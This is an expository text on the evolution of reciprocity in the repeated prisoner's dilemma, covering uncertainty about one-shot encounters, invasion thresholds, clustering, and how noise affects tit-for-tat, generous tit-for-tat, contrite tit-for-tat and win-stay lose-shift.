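People often don't know whether an encounter is the start of a relationship. Suppose that a share s of encounters last a single round, that the rest continue with probability w after each round, and that nobody can tell which kind they are in. Zefferman shows that, in the donation game, an established population of TFT players can resist ALLD if

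c/b < w(1 − s)/(1 − ws).

With b = 3 and c = 1, the lowest w that favors reciprocity is 1/3 when no encounters are one-shot, 1/2 when half are, and 5/6 when nine tenths are.

Players usually have some evidence about whether an encounter is one-shot or repeated. In *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity*, Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011) modelled how players should use this evidence, to explain why people in experiments often help anonymous strangers whom they will never meet again. They argued that natural selection might favour cooperation even among people who believe an encounter is one-shot, because they could be wrong.

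In each simulation, 500 agents played the donation game in pairs, with c = 1 and b between 1.5 and 10. Depending on the simulation, 10 to 90 per cent of pairs met for a single round, and the rest for an average of 2 to 100 rounds. Each agent saw a number that tended to be higher in repeated encounters, though the two distributions overlapped. It then played either TFT or ALLD for the whole encounter. Agents with higher payoffs left more offspring, which occasionally had small mutations, and each simulation ran for 10,000 generations.

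In one version, agents formed the most accurate beliefs the evidence allowed, and evolution could change how often they cooperated when they believed an encounter was one-shot, which at the start was almost never. With b = 3, half the encounters one-shot and a moderately informative cue, the belief that an encounter was one-shot was wrong 16 per cent of the time. Agents still evolved to cooperate in 87 per cent of the encounters they believed to be one-shot when repeated encounters averaged five rounds, and in 96 per cent when they averaged ten. With a clearer cue, the belief was wrong only 7 per cent of the time, and agents still cooperated in 47 per cent of the encounters they believed to be one-shot when repeated encounters averaged ten rounds.

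When repeated encounters average five rounds, two TFT players each earn 2 points a round, or 10 in all. An agent who plays ALLD against TFT earns 3 points in the first round and nothing after that. Defecting therefore earns 7 points less than cooperating in a repeated encounter with a TFT player, and 1 point more in a one-shot encounter. If the chance that the encounter is repeated is 16 per cent, defecting loses an average of 0.16 × 7 = 1.12 points and gains an average of 0.84 × 1 = 0.84.

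In a second version, the agents always acted on their beliefs, but evolution could change how much evidence they needed before concluding that an encounter was one-shot. With the same b, share of one-shot encounters and cue, they evolved to cooperate in about 60 per cent of encounters that were in fact one-shot and to defect in only 1 per cent of repeated ones. Delton and colleagues then repeated both simulations with Grim in place of TFT and a 5 per cent chance that an agent trying to cooperate would defect by mistake. Cooperation in one-shot encounters fell substantially only when 90 per cent of encounters were one-shot.

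### Objections to the uncertainty model

An agent in this model who opens with defection must keep defecting, even after a second round proves that the encounter is not one-shot. McNally and Tanner (2011) objected that a hesitant player could defect first and start cooperating once the relationship continued, and so would lose much less by defecting first. In *Reply to McNally and Tanner*, Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011) accepted that hesitant rivals would weaken selection for cooperating on the first move, but argued that they would not reverse it. They added that people are often generous on the first move, which a hesitant rule cannot explain.

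Zefferman tested the objection by rebuilding the model. With only TFT and ALLD, he got much the same results as Delton and colleagues. When he replaced ALLD with a rule he called DIMAS, which defects in the first round and cooperates after that, one-shot cooperation became less common.

DIMAS loses much less from an opening defection. It saves c in the first round and loses b in the second, if there is one, after which both players cooperate. With no cue, TFT can therefore resist DIMAS only if w(1 − s) is greater than c/b. With b = 3, c = 1 and half the encounters one-shot, w has to be above 2/3 instead of 1/2. Of the 250 combinations of b, w and s that Zefferman examined, 160 met the condition.

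The same reasoning shows how far the reply to McNally and Tanner holds. Suppose again that an agent's belief that an encounter is one-shot has a 16 per cent chance of being wrong, with b = 3 and w = 0.8. Opening with defection, as DIMAS does, saves 1 point and loses an average of only 0.16 × 0.8 × 3, or about 0.38, so cooperation no longer pays. With b = 10 and w = 0.9, the average loss is 1.44 points, so cooperation pays. Hesitant rivals like DIMAS can therefore remove the effect at the modest benefits in Delton and colleagues' main example, but the effect survives when cooperation is very valuable.

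In another set of simulations, Zefferman replaced ALLD with a rule that defects once, cooperates once, and then plays Grim. He also had 5 per cent of the initial agents use tit for two tats instead of TFT. One-shot cooperation almost disappeared in most of the 750 settings he tried and fell well below its starting level in all of them. Tit for two tats ignores a single defection, so an agent can defect against it in the first round without being punished.

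Delton and Krasnow (2014), in *An independent replication that the evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty explains*, replied that their model predicts this. In such a population, defecting first is best even for an agent who is certain that the relationship will last, so the agent loses nothing by mistaking a long relationship for a short one. They had assumed that reciprocity already existed and asked what uncertainty would add to it. This is a fair defence of the model's logic, but it makes the conclusion depend on that assumption. Uncertainty favours generosity towards strangers only where a bad start does lasting damage, which depends on the other rules in the population. Zefferman concluded that people would do better to learn the norms of their own group than to cooperate automatically.

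Zimmermann and Efferson (2017), in *One-shot reciprocity under error management is unbiased and fragile*, argued that the evolved behaviour is what an unbiased, rational agent would choose, so the model is not evidence that people have a special bias against seeing encounters as one-shot. The calculation with 1.12 and 0.84, for example, only compares average payoffs. Zimmermann and Efferson also found that one-shot cooperation did not reliably evolve once agents could adjust their behaviour to new information about how long a relationship would last.

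A more recent objection concerns repeated interaction itself. In *Super-additive cooperation*, Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues (2024) simulated a game in which two players take turns transferring any part of an endowment, and the recipient gets double the amount sent. A strategy consists of an opening transfer and a response to the partner's latest transfer. Cooperation evolved and lasted when players could respond only by matching the partner, always giving somewhat more or always giving somewhat less.

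Cooperation did not last once Efferson and colleagues allowed ambiguous reciprocity, which means giving more than a stingy partner and less than a generous one. In a population where everyone already gives a lot, how a player would respond to a small transfer hardly matters, so those responses drift. Ambiguous reciprocators can then spread in some of these populations, before losing out to players who always give less than they receive. Raising the number of interactions from 100 to 1,000 made little or no difference. Combining repeated interaction with competition between groups produced much more cooperation within groups.

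This game allows many levels of cooperation, so its results don't change the thresholds for TFT, Grim and WSLS. It has a cooperative equilibrium, as expected from the thresholds for such long relationships. But small random changes in how players respond can leave that equilibrium open to invasion, and making the relationship ten times longer did not prevent this.

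## How rare reciprocators spread among defectors

A lone TFT player in a population of ALLD players scores P − S less in the first round than the ALLD players score against each other, and never makes up the difference. With Axelrod's payoffs and w = 0.9, its expected score is 9 points, compared with 10 for an ALLD player. TFT players do better only when they meet each other and score 30 points each, so their success depends on how often they meet.

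### The share needed when pairs form at random

In the donation game, a TFT player expects (b − c)/(1 − w) from another TFT player and −c from an ALLD player. An ALLD player expects b from a TFT player and nothing from its own kind. If TFT players make up a share x of the population and chance decides who meets whom, the average payoffs are

TFT: x(b − c)/(1 − w) − (1 − x)c

ALLD: xb.

TFT earns more if

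x > c(1 − w)/(w(b − c)).

The right-hand side is the invasion threshold. TFT dies out if its share of the population starts below this threshold and spreads if it starts above, with an advantage over defectors that grows as TFT becomes more common. With b = 3 and c = 1, the threshold is 1/2 when w = 0.5, 1/18 when w = 0.9 and 1/198 when w = 0.99. When w = c/b, the lowest value at which TFT is a best reply to itself, the threshold is 1, which is the whole population.

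With Axelrod's payoffs and w = 0.9, a TFT player gets 30 points against another TFT player and 9 against an ALLD player, while an ALLD player gets 14 against a TFT player and 10 against another ALLD player. If a fraction x of the population plays TFT, TFT averages 9 + 21x points and ALLD averages 10 + 4x. TFT therefore does better when x is greater than 1/17, or about 5.9 per cent. In a population of 1,000 that means at least 59 TFT players, who would have to arrive more or less together because selection works against any smaller number.

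### Newcomers who meet each other more often

Axelrod's solution was to drop random matching, first in a 1981 *Science* paper with the biologist William Hamilton and again in his 1984 book. Axelrod imagines a business school teacher who trains a class to start by cooperating and then to reciprocate. The graduates join different firms but still do some of their business with one another. These newcomers are so few that natives almost never meet them, so natives still average 10 points. If p is the proportion of a newcomer's meetings that are with other newcomers, newcomers average 30p + 9(1 − p), which is more than 10 if p > 1/21, about 4.8 per cent.

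The figure of 1/17 is the share of the population that TFT players must exceed if they meet others at random. The figure of 1/21 is the share of a TFT player's own meetings that must be with other TFT players, and it sets no minimum for their number in the population. If 20 players in a population of 10,000 (0.2 per cent) use TFT, under random matching they average about 9.04 points and the ALLD players about 10.01. If a tenth of the TFT players' meetings are with each other, they average 11.1. The cluster figure is slightly lower because ALLD players rarely meet members of a tiny cluster, whereas under random matching they exploit TFT players more often as TFT becomes common.

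In short relationships the two conditions differ much more. When w = 0.5, ALLD earns 6 points from TFT, the same as two TFT players earn from each other, so under random matching TFT cannot earn more than ALLD at any share of the population. A cluster of TFT players can do so if slightly more than a fifth of their meetings are with each other. But if the cluster grows and begins to mix at random with everyone else, ALLD again earns more. Very long relationships require very little clustering. Axelrod put the requirement at one meeting in a thousand for w = 0.99654, though his own formula gives about 1.7 in a thousand.

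The amount of clustering a rule needs depends on how much it gives away to ALLD. Axelrod proved that the most efficient invaders are rules that cooperate with ALLD only once but always cooperate with their own kind once cooperation has begun. TFT and Grim both do this, whereas GTFT and WSLS go on cooperating with ALLD from time to time. The same calculation for each rule, with Axelrod's payoffs and w = 0.9, gives:

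| Rule | Its score against ALLD | ALLD's score against it | Share of population needed, random matching | Share of own meetings needed, small cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFT or Grim | 9 | 14 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| GTFT (q = 1/3) | 6 | 26 | 50% | 16.7% |
| WSLS | 4.7 | 31.05 | No share is enough | 20.8% |

Each of these rules scores 30 against itself. ALLD earns more than 30 against WSLS, so WSLS can never overtake ALLD under random matching. TFT's strictness, which can lower its score in a cooperative population, is therefore a clear advantage when most partners are defectors.

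Clustering does not help ALLD in the same way. Suppose a small cluster of ALLD players enters a TFT population. They score 14 against the natives and 10 against each other, so they average at most 14, while the natives score 30 with each other. Axelrod proved more generally that if a nice rule can resist a single newcomer, it can also resist a cluster of newcomers who all use the same rule.

### A single mutant in a finite population

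The invasion threshold assumes an infinite population, where a single TFT mutant cannot spread. In a finite population, a few TFT players can increase past the threshold by chance. *Emergence of Cooperation and Evolutionary Stability in Finite Populations* (Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues, 2004) models a population with a fixed number of players, N. At each step, one player reproduces, with a probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces a randomly chosen player. If a mutant's rule doesn't affect its fitness, its descendants have a 1/N chance of eventually taking over. Selection favours TFT replacing ALLD if the descendants of a single TFT mutant have a greater than 1/N chance of taking over.

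In a population of 20 with Axelrod's payoffs, w = 0.9 and fitness that depends entirely on payoffs, the paper's formula gives a single TFT mutant about a 12 per cent chance of taking over, compared with 5 per cent for a neutral mutant. Three TFT players are enough to outscore ALLD, so the mutant's descendants need only a little luck to reach that number. In a population of 10,000, they would have to reach almost 600 while selection works against them, which is practically impossible. Very small populations are also unfavourable, because a player who helps a partner is helping one of its few competitors. Nowak and colleagues conclude that cooperation starts most easily in populations of intermediate size.

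They found a simpler condition for weak selection, where payoffs have only a slight effect on reproduction. Let D(i) be TFT's average payoff minus ALLD's when there are i TFT players. The mutant's chance is better than 1/N if

(N − 1)D(1) + (N − 2)D(2) + … + D(N − 1) > 0.

The differences at low numbers have the largest weights because most mutant lineages die out while they are still small. In a large population, these weights give an average TFT share of one third. Since the payoff difference changes in a straight line with TFT's share, the sum is positive exactly when TFT earns more than ALLD at a share of one third. In other words, the invasion threshold must be below one third. In the donation game this means

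c(1 − w)/(w(b − c)) < 1/3, or b/c > (3 − 2w)/w.

If b = 3 and c = 1, w must be above 0.6, or an average of 2.5 rounds. An established TFT population can resist ALLD when the average is only 1.5 rounds, so TFT needs somewhat more rounds to get started than to survive. With Axelrod's payoffs, the average needed to get started is above 3 rounds in a large population, 6.75 in a population of four and 10.5 in a population of three.

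Nowak and colleagues conclude that reciprocity can replace defection starting from a single individual and that "no other mechanism is required". This is true, but under weak selection a favoured mutant may be only slightly more likely to take over than a neutral one, which has a 0.1 per cent chance in a population of 1,000. Nearly all such mutants therefore disappear, and thousands may have to arise before one takes over. If the population is large and selection is strong, clustering is a much more plausible way for TFT to start spreading.

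### Combining assortment with repetition

Assortment is the tendency of players to meet others who follow the same rule. A simple way to represent it is to let each player meet its own kind with probability r and a randomly chosen member of the population otherwise. With Axelrod's payoffs and w = 0.9, TFT then earns more than ALLD if

x > (1 − 21r)/(17(1 − r)).

The degree of assortment, r, connects Axelrod's cluster argument with random matching. With no assortment, tit-for-tat must exceed 1/17 of the population to spread among defectors. If r is 2 per cent, this threshold falls to about 3.5 per cent, and if r is above 1/21, tit-for-tat can spread from any initial share.

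Repetition also reduces the assortment that cooperation needs. In a one-round donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, rare cooperators do better than defectors only if more than 1/3 of their meetings are with each other. In the repeated game, the threshold for rare TFT players is 1/5 when w = 0.5 and 1/21 when w = 0.9. Tarnita, Wage and Nowak found that for some parameter values cooperation evolves only with both repetition and spatial structure (*Multiple strategies in structured populations*, 2011).

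Assortment may also be necessary after cooperation has begun. Van Veelen, García and colleagues (2012), in *Direct reciprocity in structured populations*, studied evolution among all the rules that can be followed by a finite-state automaton, a simple machine that switches between a limited number of internal states, each with its own move. TFT needs only two states. With repetition alone, populations alternated between cooperation and defection, and defection was substantially more frequent. Cooperation kept collapsing because rules that earned the same as the established one could spread by chance, which then allowed exploiters to spread. Adding a small amount of assortment led to high levels of cooperation, mostly through rules that respond to the partner's behaviour.

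In Axelrod's argument, clustering is needed only to start cooperation, whereas in this model it has to last. García's summary in a Max Planck Society press release, *Scientists develop new theoretical model on the evolution of cooperation* (2012), was "a bit of structure and a lot of repetition". According to the release, too much repetition can reduce cooperation when assortment is already strong, because reciprocity can protect defection from newcomers much as it protects cooperation.

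Nothing in TFT brings its players together, so the clustering must have another source. Axelrod and Hamilton suggest kinship. Relatives tend to carry the same genes, so natural selection can favour helping them even if they do not reciprocate, and cooperation that starts in families might later spread to others. Early observers of the United States Senate described widespread treachery, but reciprocity later became the norm. Axelrod suggests that the first clusters there may have been legislators who shared boarding houses, or perhaps state delegations. These sources are plausible, but he does not measure how often members of such groups dealt with each other. The low figure of 1/21 means that even a weak source of clustering would be enough, but it is not evidence that one existed.

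### When a third rule is present

The thresholds are also calculated for a population in which everyone plays either TFT or ALLD. Even a few players who follow another rule can raise or lower the thresholds considerably.

Unconditional cooperators (ALLC) make it harder for TFT to spread. With Axelrod's payoffs and w = 0.9, ALLD earns 50 points from an ALLC player, while TFT earns only 30. If 5 per cent of the population follows ALLC, the share of TFT needed under random matching rises from 5.9 to about 11.5 per cent. A group of TFT players that would have spread on its own can therefore fail to spread when ALLC players are also present.

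Suspicious tit-for-tat, which defects first and then copies its partner, has the opposite effect. Among ALLD players it always defects and earns the same 10 points as they do, so it can become more common by chance. When it meets TFT, the two take turns exploiting each other, which gives TFT about 23.7 points. Once suspicious tit-for-tat makes up about 7 per cent of the population, a single TFT player earns more than the natives without needing a cluster or luck. A population where everyone defects may therefore be much easier to invade than it looks, because some of the defectors would cooperate if their partner did so first.

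García and van Veelen (2018), in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, show that every Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, including ALLD, can be displaced in this way, with a rule that earns the same as the established one making it possible for another to spread. They argue that the level of cooperation depends more on how mutation introduces new rules than on how sophisticated the rules are.

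When strategies remember only one round, high levels of cooperation usually evolve only if b is more than twice c. *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak, 2023) reports that at intermediate mutation rates, high levels evolved even when b was only slightly larger than c, partly because mutation kept the population diverse, which made defectors easier to displace.

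## What mistakes do to each rule

Most of the results so far come from games in which nobody makes a mistake. When Knight and colleagues reran Axelrod's second tournament with a 1 per cent chance of reversing each move, TFT lost its lead. TFT, GTFT and WSLS all respond to the previous round, so one wrong move can lead to others. The harm depends on whether and how the two players return to cooperation.

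### One mistaken defection

Suppose two players who follow the same rule have cooperated for two rounds, and player A then defects by mistake in round 3. Both players see every move correctly, and neither makes another mistake. GTFT involves chance, so the table shows only one way its game might go.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFT, player A | C | C | D (mistake) | C | D | C | D |
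| TFT, player B | C | C | C | D | C | D | C |
| GTFT, player A | C | C | D (mistake) | C | D | C | C |
| GTFT, player B | C | C | C | D | C | C | C |
| WSLS, player A | C | C | D (mistake) | D | C | C | C |
| WSLS, player B | C | C | C | D | C | C | C |

With TFT, in round 4 B copies A's defection from round 3, while A copies B's cooperation. They then take turns defecting until one of them makes another mistake. With Axelrod's payoffs, each player averages 2.5 points a round during this time instead of 3.

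With GTFT (q = 1/3), B retaliates in round 4 with probability 2/3. If B does, A retaliates in round 5 with the same probability, and so on until one of them forgives a defection. A mistake leads to two retaliations on average, though about 13 per cent of mistakes lead to five or more.

WSLS players recover after a fixed delay of one round of mutual defection, just as they do after a deliberate defection.

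WSLS recovers from a mistake fastest, but a WSLS pair loses more points than a GTFT pair. Two players share 6 points when both cooperate, 5 when only one defects and 2 when both defect. A GTFT pair therefore loses 3 points per mistake on average, one for the mistake and one for each of the two retaliations. A WSLS pair loses 5, one for the mistake and four for the round of mutual defection. B bears all of the WSLS pair's loss, because A, who defected by mistake, receives 5 and then 1, the same total as from two rounds of cooperation.

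WSLS recovers like this only if the players move at the same time. *Optimality Under Noise* (Neill, 2001) shows that two WSLS players who take turns do not return to cooperation.

### Why rare errors cost tit-for-tat a quarter of its payoff

Once a mistake has two TFT players retaliating in turn, only a second mistake can end the pattern, and it may make things worse. Suppose A is due to defect and B to cooperate. If A cooperates by mistake, both return to steady cooperation. If B defects by mistake, both keep defecting until there is a third mistake.

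The Markov chain shows how much time the pair spends in each of these patterns. Let ε be the chance that a player makes the opposite of the intended move. Each row below gives the outcome of one round, with A's move first, and the columns give the chance of each outcome in the next round.

| Last round | CC next | CD next | DC next | DD next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | (1 − ε)² | ε(1 − ε) | ε(1 − ε) | ε² |
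| CD | ε(1 − ε) | ε² | (1 − ε)² | ε(1 − ε) |
| DC | ε(1 − ε) | (1 − ε)² | ε² | ε(1 − ε) |
| DD | ε² | ε(1 − ε) | ε(1 − ε) | (1 − ε)² |

Every row adds up to 1, as it must, but so does every column. If all four outcomes have probability 1/4 in one round, the chance of CC in the next is therefore 1/4 times the sum of the CC column, which is 1/4 again. The same holds for the other three outcomes. Since any outcome can follow any other, these are the only long-run frequencies, and each player averages

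(T + R + P + S)/4,

which is 2.25 points with Axelrod's payoffs.

Two tit-for-tat players spend a quarter of their time cooperating, half of it alternating and a quarter in mutual defection, however small the error rate ε is. Rarer mistakes only make each pattern last longer, about 50 rounds when ε is 1 per cent and 500 when it is 0.1 per cent.

Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, showed that TFT does drastically worse even at arbitrarily low levels of noise. Two noisy TFT players average 2.25, the same as two players who choose every move by tossing a coin. Glynatsi (2017), in *Another side of Tit For Tat*, checked this by simulating 500-round matches at different noise levels. Two noisy TFT players scored about as much as TFT did against a random player.

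"Arbitrarily low" applies only if the game is long enough. Over 200 rounds, two TFT players who start by cooperating average about 2.46 points when ε is 1 per cent. When ε is 0.1 per cent, they average about 2.90, because most pairs finish the match without a mistake. *Direct Reciprocity*, a chapter of Karl Sigmund's book *The Calculus of Selfishness*, points out that the order of the two limits matters. As errors become rarer, TFT pairs approach full cooperation if w stays fixed below 1, but not if the game never ends.

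The result also assumes that mistaken cooperation is as common as mistaken defection, which is often unrealistic. As *Direct Reciprocity* notes, players who don't want to give anything away are unlikely to do so absent-mindedly. Suppose mistaken cooperation is k times as common as mistaken defection. In the long run, TFT players cooperate with each other in a share k/(1 + k) of their moves, the level at which the two kinds of mistake balance. If k is 1/10, they cooperate in only one move in eleven and average about 1.26 points a round. If k is zero, they end up defecting forever, since no mistake can restore cooperation. GTFT and WSLS pairs don't need a second mistake to recover, so they still cooperate nearly all the time when errors are rare.

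### What each rule earns from the others

The same method gives the payoffs for every pair of rules. The table assumes Axelrod's payoffs, a very long game and very rare execution errors, with both kinds equally likely. Each entry is the average points per round earned by the rule on the left.

| Rule | Against ALLC | Against ALLD | Against TFT | Against GTFT (q = 1/3) | Against WSLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
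| ALLC | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| ALLD | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2.33 | 3 |
| TFT | 3 | 1 | 2.25 | 3 | 2.25 |
| GTFT (q = 1/3) | 3 | 0.67 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| WSLS | 4 | 0.5 | 2.25 | 3 | 3 |

Without mistakes, every entry in the table that doesn't involve ALLD would be 3. Rare mistakes leave most of these entries unchanged but greatly lower or raise the others.

ALLC and GTFT each earn 3 points a round against TFT, 0.75 more than TFT earns against itself, because one forgiving player is enough to end a series of retaliations. A player in a population of TFT players would therefore do better by forgiving some or all defections. Against ALLD, however, GTFT earns a third of a point a round less than TFT does. GTFT earns more than TFT overall unless ALLD players are at least 2.25 times as common as TFT and WSLS players together.

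The low scores between TFT and WSLS come from a three-round cycle. After a mistake, the WSLS player defects alone, then both defect, and then the TFT player defects alone. A mistake always ends cooperation, and most mistakes during the cycle do not restore it. The pair spends a quarter of its time cooperating and three quarters in the cycle, so all four outcomes are again equally common.

WSLS averages 4 points against ALLC because a single mistake can set off a run of defection. If the WSLS player defects by accident while both are cooperating, it receives T and, since ALLC never retaliates, keeps defecting and receiving T until there is another mistake. If the ALLC player defects by accident instead, the WSLS player switches to defection in the next round, with the same result. Mistakes end this exploitation as often as they start it, so both players cooperate half the time. WSLS therefore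 averages (3 + 5)/2 = 4 points and ALLC averages (3 + 0)/2 = 1.5.

With Axelrod's payoffs, WSLS and ALLD both average 3 points against WSLS as the error rate ε approaches zero. When ε is 1 per cent, two WSLS players average 2.95 points, while ALLD averages about 2.98 against WSLS, so ALLD has a small advantage in a population of WSLS players. The other entries also change little at this error rate. Two GTFT players average 2.97, and two TFT players still average 2.25.

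Grim does even worse than TFT. Once a mistake has made two Grim players defect, they return to cooperation only if both cooperate by mistake in the same round, which almost never happens when errors are rare. Their average payoff therefore approaches 1. Deliberate defections can also trigger Grim. In Axelrod's second tournament, which had no noise, some programs defected occasionally to test whether the other player would retaliate. Grim came 52nd of 62 entries and last among the 39 nice ones (Axelrod 2000, *On Six Advances in Cooperation Theory*).

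### How generous a player can afford to be

More frequent forgiveness ends retaliation sooner but makes defection more attractive. To find the limit on forgiveness, suppose a partner plays GTFT in a game that never ends, and mistakes are rare enough to ignore. A player who always cooperates averages R per round.

A player who defects once and then cooperates gains T − R immediately. The GTFT partner retaliates in the next round with probability 1 − q, which costs the player R − S. Defecting does not pay if

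(1 − q)(R − S) ≥ T − R, or q ≤ 1 − (T − R)/(R − S).

A player who always defects receives T whenever the partner forgives and P otherwise. This does not pay if

qT + (1 − q)P ≤ R, or q ≤ (R − P)/(T − P).

As with TFT, no other plan needs checking. The greatest safe generosity is therefore the smaller of

1 − (T − R)/(R − S) and (R − P)/(T − P).

With Axelrod's payoffs these are 1/3 and 1/2, so the limit is 1/3, the value used in the payoff table. At q = 1/2, always defecting would earn 3 points a round, the same as cooperating, but alternating between defection and cooperation would earn 3.25. Molander showed in 1985 that some unconditional generosity could repair TFT without risking exploitation, and Boerlijst and colleagues credit GTFT to him and to a 1992 paper by Nowak and Sigmund.

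"Safe" means only that the partner cannot gain by defecting. At the limit, the partner may not lose points by defecting either. Against GTFT with q = 1/3, a player who alternates between defection and cooperation averages exactly 3 points, the same as a steady cooperator, but the GTFT player's average falls to 2.17.

In the donation game both expressions equal 1 − c/b, which is 2/3 when b = 3 and c = 1. Every partner then earns b − c, whatever it does. Boerlijst and colleagues call rules with this property equalizers. A partner has no reason to prefer cooperating or defecting against an equalizer, so a player who wants to reward cooperation has to be slightly less generous.

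A little generosity achieves most of the benefit. With Axelrod's payoffs and a 1 per cent error rate, two TFT players average 2.25 points, two players with q = 0.1 average 2.91, and two with q = 1/3 average 2.97. Against ALLD, a player with q = 0.1 averages about 0.9 points, compared with 0.67 for one with q = 1/3. But each mistake leads to an average of nine retaliations when q = 0.1, compared with two when q = 1/3, so the lower q suits long games better than short ones.

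If the game may end, generosity has to be lower. In the donation game, a player who cooperates pays c now and raises a GTFT partner's chance of cooperating in the next round from q to 1. That round takes place with probability w, so cooperation pays at least as well as defection if

wb(1 − q) ≥ c, or q ≤ 1 − c/(wb).

With b = 3 and c = 1, the limit is about 0.63 when w = 0.9, 1/3 when w = 0.5, and zero when w = 1/3. At w = 1/3, the relationship is only just long enough for TFT to deter defection, so any forgiveness would make defection profitable.

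With Axelrod's payoffs and w = 0.9, the same reasoning gives a limit on q of about 0.26. A q of 1/3 is therefore slightly too generous, because alternating between defection and cooperation earns an expected 31.05 points against it, compared with 30 for always cooperating.

Errors are the reason to be generous, but frequent errors lower the limit on generosity further because they make a partner's response less reliable. In the donation game the limit becomes 1 − c/(wb(1 − 2ε)). With b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.9, an error rate of 5 per cent reduces it from 0.63 to 0.59.

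*When in Doubt* (Bendor, Kramer and Stout, 1991) reports a computer tournament in which noise made it hard to tell what a partner had done. TFT performed rather poorly, in sharp contrast to Axelrod's results, and the rules that did well were generally generous, meaning that they cooperated more than their partners did. Many rules besides GTFT are generous in this sense, so the tournament supports forgiveness in general but not any particular value of q.

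These results still depended on which rules were entered. Bendor (1993), in *Uncertainty and the Evolution of Cooperation*, noted that research on noise had examined only specific rules, either mathematically or in particular tournaments.

### Accepting blame for a mistake

GTFT forgives without asking who started the trouble. Contrite TFT tries to settle that question. It gives each player a standing, good or bad, and both players start in good standing. Boerlijst and colleagues, who credit the rule to a 1986 book by Robert Sugden, define it as follows:

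- A player who cooperates is in good standing afterwards.
- A player in good standing who defects against a partner in bad standing keeps good standing, because the defection was justified.
- Any other defection puts the player in bad standing.

A contrite player defects only when it is in good standing and its partner is not. If A defects against B by mistake, A loses good standing and B keeps it. In the next round, B defects and stays in good standing, while A cooperates and regains it. Both then cooperate. Together they earn 5 points instead of 6 in each of those two rounds, so they lose 2 points from the mistake, fewer than a pair using GTFT or WSLS would lose.

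Contrite TFT does this without forgiving a persistent defector. ALLD players stay in bad standing, so a contrite player keeps defecting against them and averages 1 point, like TFT. But a contrite player has to keep track of standing as well as moves. *Direct Reciprocity* explains that a run of mutual defections does not show who is in good standing, however many rounds a player remembers.

*Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) proposes a rule that needs only the record of moves and makes players responsible only for their own errors. After making a mistake, a player stops following tit-for-tat and does the opposite of what the partner last did. The player returns to tit-for-tat once both have cooperated or, to limit exploitation, if the partner defects alone twice in a row.

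*How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) compared generosity, contrition and WSLS using tournaments, theoretical analysis and simulations in which successful rules became more common. Generous TFT was highly effective when the other players had not adapted to noise. When they had adapted, contrite TFT was even better at restoring cooperation quickly without the risk of exploitation.

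Contrite TFT can repair its own mistakes, but it can repair its partner's only if the partner is contrite or forgiving too. When a contrite player defects by mistake against a plain TFT player, it accepts one retaliation and both cooperate again. But if the TFT player defects by mistake, the contrite player retaliates and the TFT player copies the retaliation. The contrite player treats this as a new offence and retaliates again. In a very long game with rare errors, contrite TFT and plain TFT average about 2.56 points with each other, while GTFT and plain TFT average 3.

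Wu and Axelrod also concluded that WSLS was not robust. In his 2000 article, Axelrod adds that neither WSLS nor a generous version of it did well when he and Wu added noise to the environment of his second tournament. This may be because WSLS gets only 2.25 points from TFT and 0.5 from ALLD in the payoff table, and Axelrod's field contained both programs like TFT and programs that exploited weak retaliation. Their conclusion applies to that field, and WSLS would have done better in one with more programs like itself or ALLC.

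### When the players disagree about what happened

Contrite TFT works only if both players agree about who is in good standing, and after a perception error they don't. If two contrite players both cooperate in round 3 but B thinks that A defected, B will think A is in bad standing, while A will think both are in good standing.

| Round | A's move | B's move | Standing afterwards, according to A | Standing afterwards, according to B |
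|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | C | C (misreads A's move) | Both good | A bad, B good |
| 4 | C | D | A good, B bad | Both good |
| 5 | D | C | Both good | A bad, B good |
| 6 | C | D | A good, B bad | Both good |

B defects in round 4 to punish an offence that A did not commit. A sees this defection as unprovoked and punishes it in round 5, which B sees as a second offence. Neither becomes contrite, because each believes its own defections were justified. They fall into the same alternating retaliation as two TFT players.

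GTFT and WSLS do not have this problem because neither rule depends on who was to blame. A GTFT player who misreads a cooperation may retaliate, but each later response may end the exchange, just as after an execution error. A WSLS player who misreads a cooperation defects in the next round. Both players defect in the round after that, then go back to cooperating.

Herrera's *Don't Look Back in Anger* applies the problem to political conflicts in which the two sides disagree about the past. A contrite player who believes that the other side defected first waits for that side to apologise by accepting punishment. If each side believes this of the other, the apology may never come, and both can remain stuck in mutual defection. To escape, at least one side must be willing to cooperate again while still believing that the other started it.

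Boerlijst and colleagues show that standing need not cause the problem. They change how it is assigned and obtain a rule called Prudent Pavlov, which is evolutionarily stable and recovers from both execution and perception errors.

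## Win-stay, lose-shift and the timing of moves

WSLS did badly in the noisy tournament that Wu and Axelrod ran with the programs of 1980, but it does much better in an evolving population. A rule that spreads soon plays mostly against copies of itself, so its score against those copies matters most. Two WSLS players recover quickly from a mistake, but only if they move simultaneously. If they take turns, a single mistake can end their cooperation, and other rules do better.

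### An evolving population of memory-one rules

The best-known evidence for WSLS comes from Nowak and Sigmund's 1993 simulations. *Chaos, cheating and cooperation* (Brembs, 1996) describes the set-up. All players used memory-one rules, and at the start of a run everyone cooperated with probability one half after every outcome. About once every hundred generations, Nowak and Sigmund introduced a few players with a new, randomly chosen rule. Rules with higher payoffs became more common, and rules that became very rare dropped out.

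No rule could be completely predictable. In the run that Brembs describes in detail, the probabilities lay between 0.001 and 0.999, which is equivalent to one mistake in every thousand moves. More than 80 per cent of Nowak and Sigmund's 40 simulations ended with a rule close to WSLS.

In the detailed run, a rule close to ALLD took over early. After 92,000 generations a TFT-like rule displaced it, and GTFT soon replaced the TFT-like rule. More forgiving rules then drifted in, which let defectors return, this time as a rule close to Grim. TFT displaced the defectors again, and then a WSLS-like rule replaced TFT and lasted until the run ended after ten million generations.

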